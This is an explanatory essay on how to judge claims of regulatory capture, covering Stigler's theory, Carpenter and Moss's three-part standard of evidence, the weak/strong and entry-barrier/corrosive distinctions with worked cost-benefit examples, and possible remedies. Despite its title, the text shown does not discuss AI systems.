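# How to tell whether a regulator has been captured: standards of evidence, and what they would require of a claim about an AI system

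## What a claim of regulatory capture has to show

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator, or the set of rules it applies, shifts toward the interests of the industry it supervises and away from those of the public. A regulator here means a public body with legal power over a line of business, such as the power to license firms, approve products, set prices, inspect premises or fine offenders. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits the hazards employers may expose workers to.

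Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that critics on the left allege capture when laws are weak or enforcement is lax, while critics on the right allege it when strict laws burden small businesses and new competitors. Nobody has compiled an index that ranks American agencies by how captured they are, and scholars have not agreed on what such an index would count, including whether one weakened rule or one missed inspection would qualify.

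Claims of regulatory capture became more common after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of research from several disciplines, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complained that the dozens or hundreds of claims prompted by the financial crisis lacked solid evidence. They made much the same complaint about the academic literature.

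### Why an industry would want a regulator on its side

The Chicago economist George Stigler based his account of regulation on the state's power to compel people to do things, which no private firm has. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) lists four things that an industry may seek from the state: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread), and legally enforced price-fixing.

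A cash subsidy is less attractive to an industry than it looks, because new firms enter the business and claim a share. A barrier to entry keeps the gain among existing firms. Stigler's example was American quotas on imported oil, which he estimated cost the country $5 billion or more a year in higher prices for petroleum products. He argued that refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new refiner. An industry may also want weaker regulation, with fewer inspections, looser limits and smaller fines. When it succeeds in getting this, Carpenter and Moss call the result corrosive capture.

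The usual explanation for why oil refiners win out over consumers, who outnumber them, is that refiners find it easier to organise. The quotas cost each consumer a little and earned each refiner a great deal, so refiners had reason to follow the policy closely, hire lobbyists and fund campaigns, while consumers had little reason even to learn that the quotas existed. According to an essay in ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the conclusion that a compact group of producers can act together more easily than a scattered public.

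### How capture became a standard explanation

The early writing on capture dealt mostly with one agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to curb the railroads' abuse of monopoly power. In *The Marasmus of the ICC* ("marasmus" means a gradual wasting away), Huntington (1952) found that until the First World War the Commission drew its political support from the farmers and commercial shippers who had pressed for its creation, while the railroads opposed the Commission. After the war the farm lobby weakened, the shippers lost interest, and the Commission came to rely on the railroads for support.

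Huntington had a good deal of evidence for the later alliance. In 1932 the Commission acknowledged that the demand for regulating truckers' charges came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum rather than maximum charges, and it endorsed truck regulation that same year. Railroad representatives then helped draft the legislation, which Congress passed in 1935 over the opposition of the main farm organisations. When the president proposed in 1950 to reorganise the ICC and several other commissions, railroad witnesses and their associates dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13.

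Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, took up the theme in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). Both men described agencies that had drifted toward an industry after their founding. Stigler went further and argued that industries often obtain regulation for themselves in the first place. His central thesis was that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that both the content of the rules and the way officials apply them mainly serve that industry. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in his article. Still, almost every serious discussion of capture since then cites him, and more than 90 articles did so in 2012 alone.

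Stigler also tried to test the theory, and the weakness of his test recurs in much of the later work. He compared the weight limits that 48 states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed hardest with railroads on short journeys, so if the railroads had shaped the limits, states with short rail hauls should have had the strictest ones, and they did. The length of rail hauls, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together accounted for about half of the variation in the limit for four-wheel trucks.

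Carrigan and Coglianese offer another explanation for Stigler's correlation. Thinly populated states tend to have long rail hauls because goods must travel further, and heavy trucks there endanger fewer people. A legislature that cared only about road safety could therefore have produced the same pattern. Since both explanations predict the correlation, it isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Prediction, effect and silence as evidence

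Scholars have long known that research on regulatory capture has an evidence problem. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of their book, call it "an open secret" and quote the legal scholar Richard Posner, who remarked in 1974 that empirical research on capture had not been systematic. In *Corralling Capture*, Engstrom finds hardly any good empirical evidence for the classic account, in which well-organised interests systematically beat diffuse ones. He notes that diffuse interests often do quite well and concentrated interests sometimes lose spectacularly. Carpenter and Moss identify several inferences that have been mistaken for proof.

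The oldest claim of capture rests on a letter from December 1892, in which Richard Olney, a prominent corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised the railroad president Charles Perkins not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the Commission to become more inclined "to take the business and railroad view of things" as it aged, and thought it wiser to make use of it.

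Scholars have long quoted the letter as a sign that even the first national regulators in the United States were captured, and it has been read on the Senate floor. Carpenter and Moss object that it is a prediction by one man with a possible interest in the matter. The letter is good evidence of what Olney expected and what he advised a client to do, but no evidence of how the commissioners later decided cases. Huntington cites Olney with approval in a footnote, but his history gives a further reason not to read the letter as a description of the early Commission. Olney himself attributed the Commission's feebleness in 1892 to the courts, and on Huntington's account the railroads kept opposing it for roughly another quarter of a century, during which Congress strengthened it and it reached the peak of its power.

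Stigler proposed a more general rule that lets analysts diagnose capture quickly. He returned to his theory in a 1975 book, where he wrote that a policy's announced goals are sometimes unrelated to its results, and that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." An analyst who follows this rule identifies who gained from a regulation and concludes that it exists to benefit them.

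Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket (2021), calls the principle "logically incorrect" and describes a counterexample that he worked out mathematically in 2004. In it, a drug regulator wants only to balance the risks of new medicines sensibly and revises their beliefs as data arrive. The regulator has seen dozens of products from an old firm and none from a new one, so they are less uncertain about the old firm's next application and can reasonably approve it sooner. Over many applications, established firms gain a lasting advantage, even though nobody has lobbied and the same rules apply to every applicant. Carpenter reports that his later work with colleagues found that this model fits the FDA's behaviour far better than Stigler's does.

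The history of drug law shows the same difficulty. Carpenter notes that the established manufacturers who stood to gain most from the federal drug statutes of 1938 and 1962 fought both of them "tooth and nail". Someone who inferred intentions from effects would wrongly conclude that these companies had been behind the laws.

The economist Roger Noll, quoted by Carpenter and Moss, explained in 1989 that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners, and for an organisation that represents them, is "virtually certain to succeed". A ban on lead in paint, for example, benefits whoever sells the alternative pigments. Because the search is equally likely to succeed whether the regulator is captured or honest, its success is not evidence of either. Noll called this a danger of tautology, since it makes the theory true by construction.

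Stigler said his theory would be contradicted if a group with more at stake and lower costs of political action lost to a group with less at stake and higher costs. To apply this test, an analyst has to measure the stakes and the political costs separately from the outcome, which a tally of winners does not do.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi's 1992 interpretation of OSHA's cotton dust standard is a smaller and more ordinary example. The standard limited workers' exposure to dust in textile mills, and meeting it required costly equipment. Viscusi observed that the large firms stopped asking for changes to the rule once they had complied. He wrote that this was "presumably" because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out.

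Viscusi may have been right, but Carpenter and Moss list several other reasons why a regulation might persist without opposition. Rules persist through inertia. The American system, with its two legislative chambers, filibuster, presidential veto and procedural requirements for agencies, makes any policy hard to change. The public may also have liked the rule. Viscusi's evidence, that some firms fell silent, is consistent with all of these explanations as well as his own. Minutes of a trade association meeting at which the large mills resolved to defend the standard against repeal would have supported his explanation over the others.

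Carpenter's chapter in the 2014 volume, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, extends this point to capture research in general. Several generations of research have shown that agency and legislative decisions correlate with what the regulated industry wanted, but few of those studies could rule out that the agency was weighing real differences between firms, or that industry and public interests happened to coincide.

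### The definition and the three-part standard

Carpenter and Moss respond with a definition that requires the missing evidence. They consider regulation captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to the advantage of the industry it governs, and when that industry intended this and acted to bring it about. One bad decision is therefore not enough. Capture can occur when a law is written or when it is applied. They use "industry" as shorthand, since a labour union or an activist group could in principle capture regulation too.

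The definition excludes a good deal that people commonly call capture. An industry may benefit from a regulation because officials made a mistake, because an agency drifted from its purpose, or because a rule that served the public also happened to suit the firms. None of these cases counts as capture unless the industry, or part of it, knowingly pushed for the result.

From the definition they derive a standard of evidence. Someone who claims that capture has occurred ought to:

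- offer a contestable model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the regulation should achieve that is specific enough for others to dispute and, if it is mistaken, to refute;
- show that policy shifted away from the public interest, so understood, and toward the interest of the industry;
- show that the industry acted, and intended the shift, and that its action was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

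The last requirement is more moderate than it first appears. Carpenter and Moss do not ask for certainty about causes, which would need something like a randomised experiment, or require the industry to account for the whole shift. But they do require evidence that the industry acted, not just that it had a motive. Nearly every firm has a motive to seek gentler treatment or fewer rivals, so if motive were enough, nearly every regulator would count as captured. Whether a diagnosis should depend on intent at all remains in dispute.

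Carpenter and Moss use an example from the news to show how far a suspicious story can fall short of proving capture. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, made a series of decisions that favoured the industry. Just over a year later, a commissioner who had cast a pivotal vote left to become a vice-president at Comcast, a company the agency regulates. Suppose a critic alleges capture and argues that the agency should have judged each decision by its effect on subscribers' prices and choices. The critic has met one requirement by offering a contestable model of the public interest. Calling the decisions friendly to industry does not establish a shift away from that model, because a decision can please a company and also serve its subscribers. The critic would have to show that subscribers did worse than they would have under the decisions the model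 recommends. The commissioner's later job also does not establish that the company did anything to obtain the votes. Carpenter and Moss compare such cases to a murder in which neighbours heard the victim quarrel with his son a few days earlier, which is a reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him.

Few cases, if any, fully meet the standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry into the airline business. Stigler had noted that the board had not let any new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938, and witnesses at Senate hearings in 1975 openly accused it of favouring the carriers. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss say, proof that the airlines' own efforts produced the policy "remains elusive".

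### Influence, benefit and detriment

According to Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, most conceptions of capture hold that industry actors influence policymakers, that they benefit privately by doing so, and that the public interest suffers. These are separate factual claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

Influence is the difference between what the regulator did and what it would have done without the lobbying (the counterfactual). An analyst can count meetings, letters and donations, but nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the analyst has to estimate it to show influence. Evidence of heavy lobbying is not enough, because a company may spend millions arguing for a decision the agency had already settled on.

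Private benefit is harder to show than it looks, because it depends on what the outcome is compared with. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades its regulator to weaken a new standard, so that the standard costs firms billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The industry is much better off than it would have been under the stronger standard, but still billions of dollars worse off than with no regulation. A claim that the industry "benefited" means little unless the person making it specifies the comparison.

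Finally, the public may have lost nothing. If the regulator was about to impose costs far out of proportion to the benefits, the lobbying that trimmed the rule may have improved it. An analyst could then prove both influence and private benefit without having found capture. The cotton dust argument, by contrast, identifies a plausible private benefit but includes no direct evidence that the mills influenced OSHA, and it does not show that the rule's survival left anyone outside the industry worse off.

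Coglianese adds that a bad result does not replace these steps. After an oil spill or a fraud, people infer capture from the failure of regulation, but laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence also produce policies that favour some interests over others.

### The price of a high standard

A test this demanding will miss real cases. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that the need to show intent "may lead us to under-diagnose capture". They accept this risk because they believe over-diagnosis is currently far more common, and because a mistaken diagnosis does harm. People who allege capture often go on to demand that the government abolish the agency or the rule, even where an imperfect regulation would still serve the public better than none.

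Their belief about which error is more common is reasonable, but it rests on judgment rather than measurement. The case studies in their volume, mostly of American agencies, found that industry had limited influence, but because the cases were chosen, they cannot establish how often accusers are wrong in general. Carpenter writes in ProMarket that his insistence on strict criteria has drawn plenty of criticism, mainly from what he calls the regulatory left.

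The critics have a point that the standard will tend to miss the influence that firms hide most carefully. Researchers can find the public comments that a trade association files, but an executive's quiet phone call leaves no record. A claim that does not meet the standard is therefore unproven, not necessarily false. Carpenter and Moss ask only that scholars whose evidence falls short be careful about what exactly they have established.

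## Naming the kind of capture: weak, strong, entry-barrier or corrosive

Carpenter and Moss distinguish several kinds of capture because evidence for one kind often doesn't support a claim of another, and because the remedies differ. A critic who says an industry has captured an agency may mean that the agency keeps new firms out of a market (entry-barrier capture) or that it no longer constrains the firms already there (corrosive capture). Critics may also disagree about whether the agency still does more good than harm (weak capture) or should be closed (strong capture).

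One distinction concerns what the industry wants from regulation. In entry-barrier capture, an industry obtains or uses regulation to keep new competitors out, which in turn favours producers over consumers. In corrosive capture, an industry gets regulation written, applied or enforced less strictly than the statute was meant to require or than would serve the public interest.

The other distinction concerns degree. Capture is weak when special-interest influence reduces the net benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. It is strong when that influence does so much harm that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a different policy and agency.

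Entry-barrier and corrosive capture can each be weak or strong, so there are four combinations. The examples below are allegations, and none meets the three-part standard of evidence.

| | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | Philip Morris lobbies for federal tobacco regulation that hampers smaller rivals, but the regulation still improves public health enough to justify its cost | Drug companies' fees lead the FDA to hurry its reviews, but the reviews still prevent more harm than they cost |
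| **Strong** | The Civil Aeronautics Board shuts out new airlines, and passengers lose more through high fares than they gain from regulation | Federal agencies exempt lenders from state mortgage laws, and borrowers lose more protection than federal rules give them |

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of Carpenter and Moss's book, gives the example of Philip Morris, which lobbied aggressively in the 2000s for regulation by the FDA. Wallach finds it easy to tell a story in which the company mainly wanted to keep out upstart competitors, but he does not say whether the capture would be weak or strong. It would be weak if the law's health benefits exceeded its costs, including whatever extra smokers paid because of reduced competition. In a similar case mentioned by ProMarket (2022), Hewlett Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs, but such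 controls could still be worth having.

Stigler and the other early theorists worried mainly about entry barriers. Carpenter and Moss believe corrosive capture has probably become more common since then. In their conclusion, they point to the growth of health, safety and environmental regulation, which has left far fewer agencies that supervise a single industry. Firms also find it easier to campaign together for lighter rules, which lower costs for nearly all of them, than for an entry barrier, which helps some and hurts others. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on a count of cases.

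The firms that cope best with a rule may still have fought it, as with the drug statutes of 1938 and 1962. Carpenter's essay in ProMarket grants that large firms could bear the costs of environmental regulations more easily than small ones, but the large firms spent heavily to oppose them. Any influence those firms had was probably corrosive.

### When a captured regulation is still worth keeping

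In a footnote to their conclusion, Moss and Carpenter express the difference between weak and strong capture as a formula. B stands for the benefits of a regulation and K for its costs. C is the loss from capture, which may take the form of lower benefits or higher costs. The Greek letter η (eta) is a cutoff, the smallest net benefit at which the regulation is preferable to the alternative. Capture is strong when:

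B − K − C < η

It follows that the value of C that divides weak capture from strong is B − K − η.

Suppose that, without capture, a food inspection programme would produce benefits of $100 million a year and costs of $60 million. If η is 0, the dividing value between weak and strong capture is $40 million. Capture that costs the public $30 million is weak because the programme still has a net benefit of $10 million, while capture that costs $50 million is strong because it leaves a net loss of $10 million. If η is $10 million, the dividing value falls to $30 million.

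The classification of cases in between depends on the cutoff. When C is 35, the programme still delivers a net benefit of 5. With η at 10, capture is strong by the formula, because 5 is less than 10. But in the introduction to the same book, Carpenter and Moss describe capture as weak so long as the net social benefits of regulation "remain positive overall", and by that wording capture of the same programme is only weak.

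The two answers differ because they compare the programme with different alternatives. The introduction's definition of weak capture compares it with having no such programme, which is worth zero. A positive η makes sense if the government could replace the programme with a better one, such as one with a net benefit of 10. The existing programme is then better than nothing but worse than the replacement. The introduction's definition of strong capture also covers cases where replacement would serve the public better, so the programme arguably fits both definitions.

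A careless choice of η can make all capture count as strong. The food inspection programme would be worth 40 without capture. If an analyst sets η at 40 because an ideal replacement would deliver that much, even the smallest loss from capture puts the programme below the cutoff. Carpenter and Moss mean something narrower by strong capture. They assume, for the purposes of their definition, that some capture may be so "robust and incorrigible" that nobody can reform it.

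A sensible η would therefore be based on a replacement that the government could really build, with deductions for the cost of building it and for industry's influence over it. Engstrom makes a related point about proposals to take power away from agencies. Congress could write more detailed laws or leave more to the courts, but industries also lobby congressional subcommittees, and litigants who appear in court repeatedly tend to come out ahead. A replacement that seems likely to deliver 40 may deliver only 10.

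Estimating B and K requires measuring the public interest, which is itself hard. Even without figures, a critic who uses the formula to allege strong capture must specify what the public would have instead.

### Far-reaching influence and serious harm

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish pervasive capture, in which influence moves policy far from the public interest, from limited capture, in which it moves policy only a little. The formula shows that pervasive capture and strong capture do not always coincide.

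A hypothetical drinking water programme has benefits of 1,000 and costs of 100. The water companies persuade the regulator to relax so many of its limits that the public loses 500. The programme's net benefit falls from 900 to 400, so capture has destroyed more than half of it. With η at 0, this capture is pervasive but weak, and the public would lose another 400 if the government responded by abolishing the programme.

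A labelling rule might have benefits of 110 and costs of 100. If an industry obtains a small change that costs the public 15, the rule's net benefit falls from 10 to −5, so with η at 0 the capture is limited but strong. The loss is only 3 percent of the loss from the drinking water programme, but the labelling rule had little net benefit to begin with.

A finding of strong capture therefore does not show that an industry dominates its regulator, and evidence of such dominance does not justify abolishing the regulation. Carpenter and Moss accept that capture could still be weak even if a regulator acts wholly in the industry's interest. An inspector who took instructions from established restaurants and closed only the dirtiest of their new rivals might still prevent a good deal of food poisoning.

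Whether the capture of a large regulation counts as more "pervasive" than the capture of a small one can also depend on how the loss is measured. In Moss and Carpenter's formula, more pervasive means a larger C, so the capture of the drinking water programme was much more pervasive than that of the labelling rule. But as a share of the net benefit the regulation would otherwise have had, the labelling rule's loss was larger, at 150 percent compared with 56 percent for the drinking water programme.

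In practice, Moss and Carpenter expect pervasive capture to be strong more often than limited capture is. They report that credible evidence of either pervasive or strong capture is hard to find, and they suspect both are quite rare. They may be right, but the evidence could also be scarce because some forms of influence leave few records.

### What each kind of influence leaves behind

An industry that uses regulation to block competitors needs the government to act, for example by passing a law, issuing a rule or refusing a licence. An investigator can find out what the government did and when. The excluded firms usually know they have lost, and they have a reason to complain, testify or sue. Their evidence may not show why the government acted, but it gives the investigator a decision to examine.

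Weakening a rule that is already in force can leave just as clear a record. When an American agency rewrites a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal and invite public comment. An investigator can compare the old text with the new and check the changes against what companies requested. Partly because of these procedures, Engstrom considers rulemaking better protected from capture than most other things agencies do.

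An agency can also weaken a rule without changing its text, by inspecting less often or dropping cases. These decisions are much harder to trace. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that the main federal statute on agency procedure does not allow courts to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Engstrom thinks scholars may have focused too much on capture in rulemaking and should worry more about it in small, individual decisions like these.

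Engstrom gives an example from his own research. Under the False Claims Act, private citizens can sue people who have defrauded the federal government, and the Department of Justice decides which of these lawsuits to join. In 2011 citizens filed more than 600 of them, and recoveries came to $3 billion. Yet until Engstrom built the first large dataset of the cases, even the members of Congress who oversee the department had no overall picture of its role. He does not claim that anyone captured these decisions, but the example shows how little outsiders may know about them, even when they involve a great deal of money.

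Blocking a rule before it exists usually leaves the least evidence. There is no text to compare with an earlier version, and often no date when anyone made a decision. The people the rule would have protected may not know that an official ever considered it. There are usually innocent explanations too, since every agency has limited staff and has to postpone some work.

Livermore and Revesz (2013), in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction*, argue that special interests may seek delay, deregulation and weak rules as often as they seek too much regulation. The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews regulations that agencies propose and weighs their costs against their benefits. Livermore and Revesz think this review can guard against capture, partly because OIRA deals with every industry, so no single industry gains much from cultivating it. But OIRA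 looks almost exclusively at what agencies do, so it has nothing to review if an industry persuades an agency never to propose a rule.

The courts do little to fill this gap. According to Shapiro, in *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, judges defer heavily to agencies that fail to act and leave politicians to hold them to account. He compares this political oversight to the Maginot Line, which the German army went around in 1940. Shapiro admits that judges struggle to assess an agency's claim that it needs more time or has higher priorities, but he wants them to demand fuller explanations. Those explanations would also give anyone investigating capture stated reasons to check.

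Livermore and Revesz propose that OIRA review petitions, which are formal requests for an agency to make a rule. A petition lets an investigator study inaction, because it records what someone asked for, when they asked and whether the agency replied. In *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, published in The Regulatory Review, they add that reviewing denied or neglected petitions would let OIRA address inaction without taking over the agencies' agendas.

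Walters (2019) collected all the petitions for rules that three agencies received from 2000 to 2016 and followed each one to its outcome. Businesses may have taken part at a higher rate than individuals and public interest groups, but Walters found little evidence of full capture through petitions. This is a reason not to assume that industries control whatever outsiders cannot easily see. However, the study does not establish how often industries block rules, because it misses any rule that nobody formally requested, including one that an agency was considering on its own until a company privately objected.

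### Corrosion by federal preemption

Carpenter and Moss illustrate corrosive capture with rulings by two federal agencies. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federal savings institutions and national banks. These rulings are examples of preemption, in which national law overrides state or local law. Carpenter and Moss describe preemption as a favourite method of deregulation in the George W. Bush administration.

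They also mention regulatory arbitrage, in which a bank chooses its markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator. Preemption can make this more attractive. If a federal charter exempts a lender from state mortgage laws, a lender that dislikes those laws has a reason to obtain a charter.

Corrosion through preemption can look like more regulation, because a federal agency issues new rulings and claims more authority. Counting rules would miss it, so an analyst has to compare the protection borrowers had under state law with the protection they had afterwards. If a state required lenders to check that borrowers could afford their loans, and the federal agency had no similar requirement, the ruling removed a protection. If the federal agency enforced an equally strict requirement, borrowers lost little or nothing.

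The rulings are good evidence that policy changed, but a federal official could have issued them believing that a single set of national rules would make mortgages cheaper. Carpenter and Moss use preemption as an example of corrosive capture but do not test it against their own standard.

### Whether corrosion alone can make capture strong

When firms weaken a regulation, they reduce its benefits but usually reduce its costs too, which limits the harm corrosion can do on its own.

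The food inspection programme described earlier has benefits of 100, costs of 60 and η at 0. If the food companies persuade the regulator to halve the programme, and benefits and costs both fall by half, the net benefit drops from 40 to 20 and capture is weak. If the companies get rid of every inspection and requirement, benefits and costs both fall to zero. The public loses the whole net benefit of 40, but it is no worse off than if the programme had never existed. Capture is still not strong, because C has only reached the dividing value and strong capture requires C to exceed it.

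Entry barriers have no such limit. If the regulator uses food inspection to drive out small producers, and the resulting price rise costs the public another 50, the programme has a net loss of 10. A larger price rise would produce a larger loss.

Corrosion leaves the public worse off than no regulation only if the remaining costs exceed the remaining benefits. This can happen when some costs remain after the benefits have gone. Taxpayers may still pay the inspectors, and companies may still fill in forms that nobody reads. If these costs come to 10, the programme has a net loss of 10. It can also happen when companies remove the most effective requirements first and leave the paperwork. If benefits fall to 20 and costs only to 35, the net loss is 15.

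Another possibility is false assurance. Carpenter (2014), in *Corrosive Capture?*, notes that an agency's power to decide which products may be sold can protect the public or give it "false confidence". People take fewer precautions when they believe that an official has checked a product. A patient who would have questioned an unapproved medicine might take an approved one without hesitation. If approval no longer means much, the patient could be worse off than with no approval system.

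False assurance can also protect the industry from reform. Olney told the railroads that nominal supervision satisfied the public's demand for supervision. Carpenter and Moss similarly argue in their introduction that an industry can always answer its critics by pointing to the agency that supposedly protects the public.

Finally, a weak regulation may displace a better one, as critics say happened with mortgages. Carpenter and Moss define "no regulation" as the absence of the particular regulation or regime, so the federal rules should be compared with what would have happened if the federal agencies had not overridden state law. Suppose the state laws had a net benefit of 25 and the federal rules had a net benefit of 5. The federal rules are better than no rules at all, but they leave the public 20 worse off than the state laws would have. Carpenter and Moss don't estimate what the real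 state laws were worth, so we can't tell from their account whether this was strong capture.

The answer changes if η is above zero. Suppose the government could create a food inspection programme with a net benefit of 10. An empty programme worth zero then leaves the public 10 worse off than it could have been, even if it wastes no money, misleads nobody and displaces no other law. Someone who alleges strong corrosive capture should therefore either identify one of those harms or describe a realistic replacement.

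### Which remedy fits which diagnosis

Carpenter and Moss's example of a leap from alleged capture to deregulation is *The Regulation of Entry*, a 2002 article by the economist Simeon Djankov and his colleagues that compared the rules for starting a business around the world. The article considered only two possibilities, good regulation that serves the public and bad regulation that serves special interests, so it had no category for regulation that special interests had distorted but that was still worth having. It concluded that the strict rules brought no visible benefits to society. Djankov and colleagues at the World Bank then set up a programme that encouraged governments to relax such rules.

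When capture is weak, the usual remedy is reform, because abolishing the regulation would throw away its remaining net benefit. Moss and Carpenter collect possible reforms from their book, including advisers independent of the industry, officials whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, consumer representatives, and more involvement by state and local officials in rulemaking. They also caution that a weakly captured agency has already resisted influence to some degree, and that a reform could damage whatever has protected it.

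Repeal makes sense when entry-barrier capture is strong, because the regulation does more harm than good and repealing it lets competitors in. Wallach points to the American deregulation of air travel, trucking and long-distance telephone calls, which began in the 1970s and which he says most people agree benefited the public. This supports the view that the old rules were harmful, but it does not show that the industries were responsible for them, which is a separate part of the three-part standard.

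Engstrom mentions more drastic responses to strong capture, such as closing whole departments or reviving the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand to agencies. He is very sceptical of reforms that depend on a claim of strong capture, and his caution seems right given how little evidence there is for such claims.

When corrosive capture is strong, repealing the regulation may give the industry what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss suggest that it may be better to replace the regulation or the agency with one that imposes the necessary limits. Moss and Carpenter give two examples of this. The Department of the Interior replaced the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and France replaced its drug regulator after a scandal over the medicine Mediator.

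Replacing an agency may not help if the problem lay outside it. In Moss and Carpenter's book, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan argues that the Minerals Management Service favoured oil production partly because voters and legislators wanted it to. If he is right, a new agency with the same instructions and political support for drilling could make many of the same decisions.

The best remedy also depends on how the corrosion causes harm. If a regulation now produces only paperwork and the government has no workable replacement, repeal would at least save the cost of the paperwork. If a federal ruling has displaced good state laws, withdrawing it would let them apply again. If people are relying on worthless approvals, the agency could start checking products properly or stop approving them.

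Even a correct diagnosis of degree and direction may not be enough to choose a reform, because collusion and lack of expertise can look much the same from the outside and may need different remedies. Some economists recommend dividing responsibility for an industry among several regulators, so that a company would have to win over all of them. This could work if officials are colluding with companies. But the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in complicated fields such as finance, regulators may depend on companies because they lack expertise of their own. Moss and Carpenter point out that dividing such a regulator could make this worse, because each new agency would have even less.

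### Posner's objection to the word "capture"

The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner, who had complained in 1974 about the state of research on capture, later questioned whether the term was still useful. In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, Posner (2014) uses "capture" to mean the subversion of an agency by the firms it regulates. He compares this to a war that the firms have won, making the agency their "vassal". He does not count it as capture if the legislature meant the regulation to serve the industry.

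Posner argues that regulation has changed too much since the 1970s for the idea of capture to be helpful. Governments have abolished many of the old controls on prices and entry, and newer agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency regulate many industries at once. Firms now mostly want weaker rules that cost them less, rather than control of an agency they could use against competitors. Posner therefore suggests, in a passage Wallach quotes, that the term should be retired "perhaps in the interest of clarity."

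Moss and Carpenter agree with Posner about how regulation has changed, but they prefer a broader definition of "capture", under which the term is still relevant. The disagreement is about how to use the word, and their reply gives Posner no reason to adopt their usage.

A better argument for the broader definition comes from Stigler's best-known examples, occupational licences and truck weight limits, which Carpenter and Moss observe were mostly the work of state legislatures. Posner's definition would exclude any of these laws that a legislature passed to serve an industry, even though almost everyone cites Stigler's article on capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers regulation "in law or application", so it includes industry influence over legislators as well as agencies.

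Wallach thinks people who accuse an agency of capture often avoid explaining why its policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends the policy as a tool of special interests. He worries that broadening the definition to include corrosive capture lets people who want stricter regulation use this tactic too.

The three-part standard does not permit the tactic, but people outside universities don't have to follow it when they use the word "capture". A critic who accuses mine inspectors of "corrosive capture" has made clear that they think the mining companies wanted weaker enforcement, but they still have to show that stricter enforcement would have been better for the public.

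## Choosing a measure of the public interest

To show that stricter mine inspection would have been better for the public, a critic has to define "better." It could mean fewer deaths, a larger surplus of benefits over costs, or closer compliance with the mining statute. Stricter inspection can be better by one of these measures and worse by another, so a finding of capture may depend on which measure the critic chose.

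Carpenter and Moss do not settle on one measure of the public interest. Their standard requires a "defeasible" model of it, meaning one that could be shown to be false if it were, which rules out empty or circular definitions.

The claim "The agency should inspect every underground mine four times a year, because fatal accidents rise when inspectors come less often" is defeasible, because someone could check the accident figures or argue that inspectors should spend their time at the worst mines. "The agency should protect miners from corporate greed" is not defeasible, because no inspection record could contradict it.

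Engstrom explains that the requirement matters because people can present virtually any policy as serving the public interest. A bank that wants to hold less capital can say that it would lend more to small businesses, and its opponents can say that more capital would prevent a bailout. Without a stated measure, each side can call the other's preferred rule a product of special interests.

### The purpose of the statute

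In a 2016 essay republished in ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking for the public interest in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and, if challenged, the courts have upheld. Capture then means that special interests have shaped policy to serve the industry rather than the statute's intent.

A statute's purpose can serve as the measure only if it is clear enough to compare with the agency's decisions. Much of the evidence is public, including the statute's text, the legislative debates and the agency's stated reasons. Courts already assess whether agencies have followed legislative intent, although Carpenter thinks they are poorly suited to deciding whether an industry's influence amounts to capture. The measure also separates capture from bad policy, because an inefficient regulation may be what Congress ordered.

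Many statutes are too vague to serve as a measure of the public interest. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, describes most American regulatory statutes as aspirational, meaning that they call for as much protection as is reasonable given costs and other considerations. The law behind OSHA sets a goal of safe and healthful working conditions "so far as possible". The drinking water law requires limits as close as "feasible" to a level that harms nobody. An agency could defend a wide range of limits under either law.

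Shapiro's solution is to presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour, and then let the agency or the firms defend those policies. This is a reasonable way to decide which agencies to investigate but a poor measure of the public interest, because it treats whatever the industry wants as probably bad for everyone else. An agency that granted a series of sensible requests would be presumed captured until the policies were defended.

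The statutory measure fails when the industry shaped the statute. Shapiro points out that an agency is carrying out a defective mandate when it delivers a subsidy or loophole that lobbyists won in Congress. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers capture "in law", so Carpenter's later measure would miss some cases the definition includes.

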